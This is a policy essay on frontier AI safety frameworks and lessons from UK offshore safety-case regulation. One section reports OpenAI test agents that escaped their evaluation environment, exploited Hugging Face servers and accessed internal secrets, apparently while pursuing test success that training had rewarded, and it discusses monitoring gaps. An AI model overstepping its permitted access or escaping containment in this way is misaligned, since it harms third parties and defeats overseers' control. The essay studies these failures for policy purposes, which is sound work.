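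Other scores are probably too generous. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images met the indicators automatically. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but this also helps them advertise the models. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed the companies' behaviour. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, describing what they did to fulfil it.

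The table sets these results beside the two assessments of frameworks, for the developers that appear most often in this debate.

| Developer | Framework score against 65 criteria, 2025 | Framework grade in the AI Safety Index, July 2026 | White House indicators met, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% (Google) |
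| Meta | 21% | C- | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | D | Did not sign |

The percentages come from different tests, so the gap between the first and last columns doesn't measure anything by itself. But Meta could show that it had met two-thirds of the White House indicators while its own framework scored 21%, so a company can have a good record on broad promises even if it has made few precise ones.

Some failures are easier to establish because a document is missing. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published the framework they promised. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

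Grok 4 also shows how a company can avoid breaking a promise by removing it. A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework came out in August without them. The timing doesn't prove why xAI dropped them, just as it doesn't prove why Anthropic changed its AI research threshold. But a study that compares a company's conduct only with its current framework would find no breach in either case.

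### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Two models, working as agents that carried out long tasks on their own, left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of this, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI attributes all this to the agents' attempts to complete their tests. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting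 their surroundings, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these warnings could have led it to act earlier.

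It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its framework. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating for cybersecurity required safeguards against the model acting on its own, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". A test may not count as a deployment, in which case the framework did not yet require the safeguards that mattered most here.

OpenAI's framework can apply to a model during development if the company forecasts that the model might pose a severe risk at that stage. It also covers in-house agents that go substantially beyond existing ones. Both provisions depend on OpenAI recognising how capable a model is, and it had underestimated the research model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

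One general clause may have applied. In it, OpenAI promised to review its safeguards if it found reasonable evidence that they were not working as expected. Agents reaching the internet from a closed test look like that sort of evidence. But the clause sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to stop the work in the meantime. The staff who investigated the June alert and let the evaluation continue could argue that they had reviewed the safeguards.

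In the 2025 text, OpenAI had warned that a model with High cyber abilities might get around isolation and monitoring if it could also work for long periods without direction. But in August it said that it had concentrated its monitoring on in-house use of frontier models and on major training runs, and had not monitored every run where a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

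Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself risky. OpenAI's framework calls for testers to use a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, so that they can find out what an attacker could get from the model. Based on tests it ran after the break-in, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI was controlling its customers' use of its models better than it controlled its own experiments.

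The harm to Hugging Face was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it seems too generous to conclude that the framework achieved its purpose. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and this narrow goal may have limited the damage more than any safeguard did. A more capable model with worse goals could have used the same gaps in containment. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

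OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review of the break-in with external advisers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis in August. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That week excludes the May observation and the decision to carry on after the June alert, which would reveal most about whether OpenAI acts on its own warnings.

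### Astra and the clause on halting development

OpenAI was developing Astra at the time of the break-in, though Astra had no part in it. Astra tested the framework's strictest rule. OpenAI had written that it would "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

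| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the break-in in July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case. Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused any Astra work that fell short of new security controls. |
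| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause. Kept its largest planned training run on hold and many Astra workloads paused. |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run. |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. |

OpenAI halted some of Astra's development but continued work that met the new controls, at a smaller scale. OpenAI could defend this by saying that it had specified the controls by the time it rated Astra Critical, and that in early August it had only been unable to rule that rating out. A critic could reply that the framework calls for extreme caution even with models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and that the promised update had still not appeared on 18 August, when OpenAI was announcing that it would revise the text. The framework doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't define a Critical standard or require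 OpenAI to publish one.

Substantial evidence supported the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

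OpenAI also published some of its evidence on the safeguards. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations modelled on the July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the forbidden requests, and OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch those. OpenAI itself judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

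OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work by misclassifying it as misuse, even when it was unrelated to cybersecurity.

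### Who decided when to stop

These events support two readings of company frameworks, and both are partly right.

On the favourable reading, the framework made OpenAI take expensive measures that it would otherwise have put off. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the August controls as a direct consequence of the finding on Astra, which OpenAI had reached the night before. OpenAI also says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was under commercial pressure at the time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August, while Anthropic had reportedly reached $47 billion by May. OpenAI also announced that its next product might be dangerous, which a company would be unlikely to do if it treated its framework only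 as publicity.

The framework was only one of the causes, though. OpenAI stopped its research runs and paused reinforcement learning because agents had attacked another company, and it might well have done so without a framework. The threshold led more clearly to the extra monitoring, the restricted release, and the pause on Astra work that fell short of the new controls.

On the unfavourable reading, OpenAI alone decided when and how much to stop, and when to start again. It went from being unable to rule out the Critical level to declaring the safeguards sufficient in less than four weeks, though that may have been enough time. OpenAI had said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would help test Astra's capabilities, but nothing in the framework gave them a vote on the release. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also aims to recommend measures that are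 as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The favourable reading is a better explanation of why OpenAI slowed down in August than a reason to expect the same next time. OpenAI's leaders had just seen their own agents break into another company, and the public knew about it. A company that had a less alarming incident, or a closer competitor, could read the same clauses and pause for only three days.

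There is also a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported move as part of a restructuring. Senior staff had apparently moved to other teams to handle cyber and biological threats, and Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had recently left the company. OpenAI told ETV Bharat that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders in all three tracked areas report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

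The two accounts may describe the same change. If specialists now work in separate teams under one head of safety, OpenAI can say that their work continues even though a former member can say that the team no longer exists. The arrangement could work better if it puts the testers closer to the people who build the models, but it could also make it harder for the testers to object. The framework assigns the review to the Safety Advisory Group and the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, so the company could probably reorganise the testers without breaking any promise in it.

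## How have state-set safety goals worked in other hazardous industries?

OpenAI decided on its own when work on Astra could resume, but the operator of an oil platform in British waters can't pump any oil until a regulator accepts its written explanation of why the platform is safe enough. Britain adopted this system after a disaster, and it comes close to the state-set arrangement proposed for AI.

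### Piper Alpha and the case against detailed rules

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform. They killed 167 people, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Night-shift workers had restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped where the valve had been and ignited.

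Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations (Barrell, 1992). At the time, offshore operators had to follow regulations made under a 1971 Act, and detailed guidance notes explained how to comply. Cullen thought that many of these rules imposed solutions when they should have set objectives, and that technology had made some of them outdated. He also saw a danger that operators would put compliance ahead of broader safety, and would avoid a better method if the guidance described a different one. He quoted and broadly endorsed an industry representative's view that "safety cannot be legislated" beyond minimum standards.

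The accident illustrates his point. A rule requiring a safety valve on the pump would have made no difference, because the pump normally had one, the day shift had a good reason to take it off, and the night shift didn't know it was missing. American officials later found a similar gap in their own offshore rules. According to the National Academies, they concluded from accident investigations and inspection records that detailed requirements were not producing good communication between operators and contractors, systematic analysis of dangerous jobs, or rigorous maintenance. They took years to require safety management programmes, and issued the rule six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010.

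Cullen also sharply criticized the Department of Energy's safety inspectors and recommended that HSE take over their work (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The department had a conflict of interest because it was responsible both for offshore safety and for developing Britain's oil. An official review had supported the existing approach in 1980, eight years before the disaster.

The government accepted all the recommendations and had made four new sets of regulations by March 1996, according to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament. The new regime still included specific instructions. For example, one regulation requires operators to provide a safe means of evacuation, and HSE's guidance suggests enclosed motor lifeboats with places for 150% of the people on board. Operators can justify another standard, but those that follow the guidance count as compliant, so a cautious company can still treat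 much of the regime as a list of instructions.

### From the duty to the accepted safety case

British law requires operators to make risks "as low as is reasonably practicable", rather than setting a maximum probability of an explosion. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision, courts have taken "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

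Suppose, with invented figures, that a fire wall would cost £1 million, last 20 years, and lower the yearly chance of a fire that kills 50 people by one in 10,000. On average it would save 50 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.1 lives. If officials value each life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, a fifth of the cost. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the wall. The legal test might still require it, because someone has to judge whether a cost five times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

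A goal of this kind gets stricter by itself as precautions become cheaper. But it is hard to check, because checking depends on probability estimates that come largely from the operator. A speaker from a North Sea coastal community told the National Academies committee that operators may have too much responsibility for ranking risks and deciding how to control them.

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the current rules, require a safety case for every installation. In it, the operator must show that it has identified all the hazards that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each one is, and chosen suitable controls. It must also show that its management system is adequate to ensure it complies with the law, including where contractors do the work. The operator must have arrangements for auditing whether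 that system is adequate, and the auditor can be an employee if they are independent enough to be objective.

Most of these documents are several hundred pages long, according to officials and industry representatives who spoke to the National Academies committee. Operators must consult workers' safety representatives when they prepare one, but don't have to accept their proposals.

The regulator then decides whether to accept the case. For oil and gas, the regulator is formally HSE and a government minister acting jointly. The main steps are listed below. The regulator can shorten most of the notice periods.

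| Event | What the operator must do | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A new production platform | Submit the case at least six months before operation | Refuse to accept it, so that operation cannot start |
| A drilling rig that will work in British waters | Submit the case at least three months before moving the rig there | Refuse to accept it, so that the rig cannot move there to operate |
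| A material change to the case | Submit the revision, usually at least three months ahead | Refuse to accept it, so that the old version still applies |
| Five years since the last full review | Review the whole case and send in a summary of the results | Order a further review at any time |
| The regulator finds a weakness | Submit revisions by a deadline at least 28 days away | Suspend the case if the revisions are unacceptable, so that the platform must stop |

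HSE officials usually challenge a decision in a safety case by asking for more detail and justification, and the law directs them to help operators improve weak cases. An operator can therefore expect a long exchange before any refusal.

The regulations also require an independent verifier. This person or firm examines the parts of the installation, including software, that could cause a major accident if they failed or that are meant to prevent one. The verifier checks designs, tests equipment, examines work in progress, and reports any problems to the operator. Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for.

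The operator selects its own verifier and can overrule it, but it must write down any reservations the verifier expresses about the scheme for checking critical parts. It must also keep the verifier's reports at an address it has given to the regulator. After considering the reports and reservations, it must state that its list of critical parts and its plans for maintaining them are suitable.

Once the regulator has accepted a safety case, the operator must follow the procedures in it that affect safety or the environment. Breaking them is an offence, but the operator has a defence if, in an emergency, following the procedure would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise the case. The operator writes these procedures itself, as an AI developer writes its own framework. But Anthropic can publish a looser version of its framework on the day the new version takes effect,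 whereas an operator must wait for the regulator to accept any material loosening of its safety case.

If an activity significantly raises the risk of a major accident, the operator must also, without waiting for a revision, reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable, stopping the work if necessary. It must tell the regulator within 24 hours of taking these measures.

HSE checks all this by sending teams of specialists, who typically visit for two or three days, with notice, and rate how well the installation complies. Poor performers get more frequent and deeper inspections. In 2015, HSE carried out 92 investigations and 135 planned inspections of 104 installations, and found more than 750 failures to comply. It issued enforcement notices in 35 instances, fewer than one for every 20 failures. American inspectors, who make shorter and sometimes unannounced visits to more than 2,000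 installations, issued 2,400 notices in 2016. HSE prefers to work with the operator until the problem is solved, which could explain why it issued so few notices, but it could also be too lenient.

### Who has to prove what

Before a platform starts work, the operator has to convince the regulator, HSE, that the measures in its safety case meet the law. HSE doesn't have to show that the platform is dangerous. If HSE tells the operator that the measures are insufficient, the operator may not run the platform until HSE changes its mind. HSE must give reasons when it orders a revision or suspends a case.

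An operator can appeal to a government minister, but the regulator's decision stands during the appeal. The platform earns no money in that time, so the company gains nothing by dragging out the dispute.

The company also bears the burden of proof in a criminal court. Under Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a defendant accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975, an MP asked the government to reverse this. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants would already have had to consider what was practicable as part of their duties (Hansard, 1975).

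Suppose a fire kills several workers on a platform without the fire wall described above. The operator would have to show that the wall was not reasonably practicable. It would have a defence if its engineers had considered the wall and recorded sound reasons for rejecting it, but its case would be much harder to prove if nobody had considered the wall. This burden of proof gives companies a reason to do the analysis before anyone asks for it. Conviction for the most serious breaches of the 2015 regulations can bring a fine and up to two years in prison.

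### What the outcome evidence can show

There is good evidence that Britain changed how companies manage offshore safety, but much weaker evidence that it reduced the risk of another Piper Alpha. The British and Norwegian officials, industry representatives and union representatives who briefed the National Academies committee all believed the risk had fallen. They thought operators had gained more freedom to fit precautions to their own platforms and had taken more responsibility for safety. The agreement between unions and companies gives this view some weight, but these people helped to run the system, and they acknowledged that its effect was hard to measure.

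Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority combines reports of gas leaks, fires, loss of well control and similar incidents into one weighted indicator of the risk of a major accident. By this measure, the risk fell by about 50% in roughly the decade before 2018. That is encouraging, but the fall may not be due to Norway's goal-based rules, which were adopted long before it, following the Alexander L. Kielland disaster of 1980. Better technology could have caused the fall, and there was no comparison group. The result also depends on how well the weights reflect the danger of each type of incident.

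Counting disasters directly would avoid the weights, but disasters are too rare for the count to show much. Suppose that each of 300 platforms has a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster every year. The industry would expect one disaster every 33 years, or one every 67 years if new rules halved the risk. The chance of seeing no disaster in 25 years would be about 47% at the old level of risk and 69% at the new one. Either 25 years without a disaster or a single disaster in that time would therefore be only slight evidence about whether the rules had worked.

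Ordinary accident figures don't solve the problem either. The National Academies committee warned that reducing foreseeable injuries to workers may have little discernible effect on the causes of explosions and capsizings. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* similarly observes that safety standards in British waters were normally high, but major disasters had pushed up the fatality figures. The committee concluded in its *Summary Assessment* that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research on which types work, and under what conditions, is lacking.

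The industry had itself asked for some of the British reforms. *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that the operators' association had proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry. The association's director general expected operators to have spent £750 million on safety measures between the disaster and the end of that year. But Charles Woolfson argued in Times Higher Education that companies had then used the idea of goal-setting to keep a great deal of discretion. He said that they dismissed specific targets as old-fashioned and had in effect vetoed one set of regulations after another.

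Companies may well like goals both because goals suit complicated platforms and because goals are harder to enforce. The safety cases that HSE accepted could show how demanding it had been, and therefore how much discretion companies have. But accepted safety cases are not public, and even the National Academies committee could not review one.

### Four pitfalls of performance standards

A measurable performance standard avoids some of these difficulties. But *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that the arguments for such rules were still largely theoretical, with little research on how the rules perform. Coglianese's article in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, describes four ways they can go wrong.

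Companies and regulators can fight over how strict to make a performance standard, though people sometimes expect its flexibility to reduce arguments by leaving engineering to the engineers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued many performance standards for emissions, and both businesses and environmental groups have sued it over them.

Fraud and gaming are more serious problems. For seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides. Its software apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory equipment and kept emissions low during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The law prohibited such "defeat devices", but the EPA's checks had not caught them. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the deception came to light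 because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

In the 1990s, the EPA had already seen a case very similar to the Volkswagen scandal. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to pass a laboratory test and then switch to a more powerful and dirtier mode on long drives. The trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths. In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest settlement the EPA had obtained in an enforcement case. Coglianese and Nash think the agency could readily have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal.

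A company can also meet the test while missing its purpose, which Coglianese calls "teaching to the test". This can be hard to distinguish from cheating. The truck engines passed the official test, which averaged their emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. The manufacturers denied using illegal devices, and the EPA settled without a court deciding whether they had.

The last pitfall, tunnel vision, can occur even when companies act in good faith. American regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines and hazardous household products, and manufacturers complied. But adults also struggled to open the containers, and many left aspirin bottles open, which increased children's risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers.

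Air bags had a similar history. The original crash test used dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed air bags for men that size. The bags saved many people, but they also killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required tests with dummies of different sizes. They could correct both mistakes because they saw the resulting injuries and damaged cars soon enough. A regulator would have more trouble noticing that a standard is too narrow if it is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

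Not all of these problems carry over to safety cases. An offshore operator can't program its platform to pass a laboratory test, because the regulations don't reduce safety to a single measurement. But its safety case can describe careful procedures that staff don't follow, or contain a long analysis that omits an awkward question. HSE's inspections are meant to catch the first problem, but its specialists can catch the second only if they know which question is missing.

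### Plans that changed practice and a case that didn't

The best-known statistical evidence on rules that require companies to plan concerns pollution, where harm is common enough to count. Fourteen American states passed laws requiring factories to analyse their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to use or release less. Most did not require factories to carry out their plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared the records of about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws, before and after the laws took effect. Toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more at factories that had to plan, but the effect faded after about six years.

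A duty to plan can therefore change what companies do even if nobody sets them a target. The evidence is limited, though, because the factories reported their own releases, and the states that passed these laws may have differed from others in ways the comparison missed. The plans may also have worked mainly by drawing attention to waste that was costing the factories money. If so, the gains would run out once managers had made the easy savings. Precautions against rare disasters usually save no money in an ordinary year, so planning alone may do less to encourage them.

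The loss of a British military aircraft shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a very hot pipe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

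He found that the safety case should have caught the danger but had become a paperwork exercise. The people who worked on it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They looked for documents to confirm that belief rather than for dangers that might disprove it. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, did not check the work properly, and the ministry accepted the case.

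All the elements of the method were present, including a hazard list, an independent adviser and formal acceptance. But the ministry was the customer, operated the aircraft, and decided whether the safety argument was good enough, so it had little reason to look for a flaw that would ground its own planes. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the main risks, and write them so that the people who ran the equipment could understand and use them.

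A platform operator could make the same mistake, and the five-year review might not correct it, because reviewers who already believe a document will probably confirm it. The offshore regime adds a regulator that doesn't own the platform and can keep it from operating.

### Conditions that recur where the approach worked

The record supports state-set goals under certain interdependent conditions. One is that someone must be able to measure the outcome or something closely connected to it. The factories Bennear studied had releases to report, and regulators learned about air bags from crashes. Volkswagen evaded a clear numerical limit because officials measured the wrong thing. In New Zealand, according to Coglianese, performance-based building regulation contributed to a crisis of up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings.

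Offshore regulators cannot measure disaster risk directly, so they rely on data about leaks and near misses. The National Academies committee thought that such data might not track the risk of major accidents closely enough to serve as binding targets, but could help regulators and companies see whether their safety measures were working. At a conference marking the anniversary of Piper Alpha, Cullen said he was struck by how often major accidents had followed warning signs. OpenAI had such signs in May and June 2026, before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Such data help only if someone has both the duty to act on them and the power to stop the work.

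The regulator also needs to understand the technology about as well as the companies do. When the National Academies committee studied HSE's offshore division, it had about 125 staff, including specialists in wells, electrical systems, diving and emergency planning, and reviewed about 100 safety cases a year. HSE charges operators for the hours it spends on reviews and inspections, which helps pay for these experts. It still struggles to recruit and keep them when the industry pays much more. Norway's regulator had to retrain its staff and hire many technical experts when it moved away from detailed rules.

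American regulators might find the same approach harder to use. The committee thought that the close collaboration of the North Sea regimes would be impractical for the US offshore regulator, which works in a more adversarial legal system. Collaboration also has a drawback, since HSE's method depends on private discussions with operators, which the public can't follow.

When an offshore operator claims to have identified all the hazards, HSE can compare its list with decades of fires, blowouts and structural failures. Britain now also applies this goal-based approach to carbon storage and hydrogen production at sea, through the 2015 regulations, as amended. HSE's *Offshore oil and gas* notes that duties in these industries changed on 6 April 2026. Lawmakers did much of this by widening definitions, which suggests that a goal-based regime can take in a new technology faster than a rulebook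 can. But there is less experience with these industries, so officials will have less evidence for judging whether an operator's list of hazards is complete.

Finally, the regulator must be able to refuse approval, and its refusal must stop the activity. The ministry could have rejected the Nimrod's safety case, but nobody outside it had both the authority and a reason to do so. HSE can prevent a new platform from opening and suspend an existing one. Operators can probably tolerate a six-month review before they start, because a platform takes years to build and runs for decades. AI development moves much faster. OpenAI cleared Astra in less than four weeks, so a regulator with HSE's powers would have to work much faster than HSE or make the company wait.

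## Can a safety goal for frontier AI be stated so that it can be checked?

HSE can refuse a safety case because British law gives it a goal to judge the case against. A legislature could write a goal for frontier AI in one sentence, for example that developers must not let their models help anyone cause mass deaths. Regulators would find it harder to check, before any deaths occur, whether a developer has met that goal. They can measure some of what matters, such as how often a model's filters fail under attack, but they will have to judge the rest from the developer's argument.

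### The objection that AI has too many uses

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that regulators can set outcomes for general-purpose models except in narrow uses. They compare such a model to a Swiss army knife, because people use it for whatever they like and its dangers depend on the use. A restaurant might have a model take orders, which seems harmless, and later let it answer questions about allergens, where a mistake could kill someone. A standard written for taking orders would not have covered the allergen answers.

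Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that a performance standard works only if the regulator can specify the problem in advance and then test or monitor whether firms comply. They expect both to be difficult. They mention an MIT database of AI risks with more than 1,000 entries, and they think the outputs a regulator would worry about are often too numerous or too hard to define. Regulators can't easily control the design instead, because small changes in training can have large, unexpected effects on what a model does.

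They would therefore rely on management-based regulation, with auditors or officials checking each developer's plans. Developers know more than regulators about how people use their models, so they are better placed to notice new problems, "assuming they have the right incentives". That is a large assumption, and Schuett and colleagues start from the premise that developers do not have those incentives.

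Coglianese and Crum allow some exceptions. An AI braking system could face the same test as any other brakes, because it performs a single function. They also accept targeted rules for well-specified risks, such as a rule that a chatbot must give crisis hotline details when someone asks how to harm themselves.

### Narrowing the goal to a few catastrophes

Much of this objection applies only if the goal has to cover every harm. A legislature can set a goal limited to mass deaths without listing the ways people use AI or anticipating the restaurant's allergens. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that laws in California and New York already define a catastrophic risk by its size, as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

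Meta's framework already narrows the problem in this way by starting from catastrophic outcomes. Meta says this keeps it from spreading its efforts across many theoretical risks (quoted in Stelling and colleagues). A legislature can also choose a short list of disasters, as Meta has done. A public campaign for "red lines" calls for clear and verifiable limits on risks that everyone finds unacceptable, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

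Monitoring is still a problem, and a narrower goal may make it worse, because catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to show whether the goal is being met. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may also use identical words to ask how a virus spreads. Some catastrophes are hard to define as well. A death toll is clear, but developers could lose control of a model long before anyone was hurt.

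Anterola and colleagues provide a useful test of how far narrowing helps. They tried to turn the main frontier companies' thresholds for three dangers into common minimum standards that outsiders could check.

- **Cyberattacks.** They could estimate the harm that a model would add, but only with many uncertain assumptions.
- **Biological weapons.** They used the same method and found too little evidence to justify any number.
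- **Automated AI research.** They dropped the attempt to estimate harm, and proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress.

Biological attack is probably the easiest of these dangers to describe to a legislature, yet it is the one they couldn't justify a number for. The measure for AI research is more practical, but the warning could come late, because a break in a trend is visible only after progress has sped up.

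Coglianese and Crum therefore seem right about monitoring, though their argument about specifying safety goals seems less convincing. Developers would still need to search for the many routes to a disaster, so management duties remain necessary. But the state could specify which disasters those duties are meant to prevent, and reject inadequate management plans. Coglianese and Crum come close to this position when they suggest that regulators might have to approve the management plans of firms with riskier systems.

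### Four ways to write the goal

A legislature or regulator could write the goal as a limit on the probability of a stated harm, as a capability threshold, as a required strength of safeguards, or as a general duty of reasonable care. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of goal | Example | What would count as evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit on probability** | The chance that this model helps cause an attack killing more than 50 people must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. | A risk model based on past attacks, test results and expert estimates | Many of the inputs are guesses. |
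| **Capability threshold** | Nobody may release a model that can break into a well-defended company network on its own. | Tests in which skilled people try to draw out everything the model can do | A model can be capable without being dangerous, or dangerous in a way the threshold leaves out. |
| **Strength of safeguards** | Ten experts with 500 hours each must fail to get forbidden biological advice from the model. | The results of that attack, with a record of what the experts tried | Real attackers may be better, more numerous or more patient. |
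| **Reasonable care** | The developer must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse. | What the developer knew, which precautions it considered, and what careful competitors did | Nobody may know what the duty requires until a court decides. |

The limit on probability comes closest to what the public cares about. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They do this for attacks with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

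Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt a certain attack 200 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm is $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. But if the success rate with the model is really 4%, the model adds $500 million. An error in one input can therefore change whether the developer is judged to have met the goal.

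When an attack has several stages, its estimated success rate is the product of several guesses, one for each stage. If an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of five stages, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 60% per stage, it succeeds almost 8% of the time.

Anterola and colleagues say they chose their values for illustration. Even the total cost of cybercrime is uncertain. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A rule that allowed AI to add 1% to this cost would permit $5 billion of extra harm on the central estimate, and from $1 billion to $10 billion across the interval. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to state its assumptions and others can dispute them, but it is too weak for a regulator to treat the result as a measurement.

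Capability thresholds avoid most of these guesses, which may be why companies prefer them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk and don't express the likelihood or severity of harm. Harm also depends on how people get access to the model. Anterola and colleagues expect less harm if only vetted customers can use it, and possibly more if the developer publishes the weights.

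The wording also affects what an auditor has to show. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. Google DeepMind's threshold requires enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues think the two describe roughly the same danger, but a model could cross the first and not the second. An auditor could use tests alone to show that a model crosses OpenAI's threshold, but would also have to estimate harm to show that it crosses Google DeepMind's.

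How much harm counts as "additional" also depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. A developer that compared its model with those already on the market would find less additional harm, even though the model was just as dangerous.

Safeguard tests give the most direct measurements. One possible requirement mentioned by Schuett and colleagues is a set level of robustness to "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). But a safeguard can meet a strict standard and still leave open a route that the standard doesn't cover.

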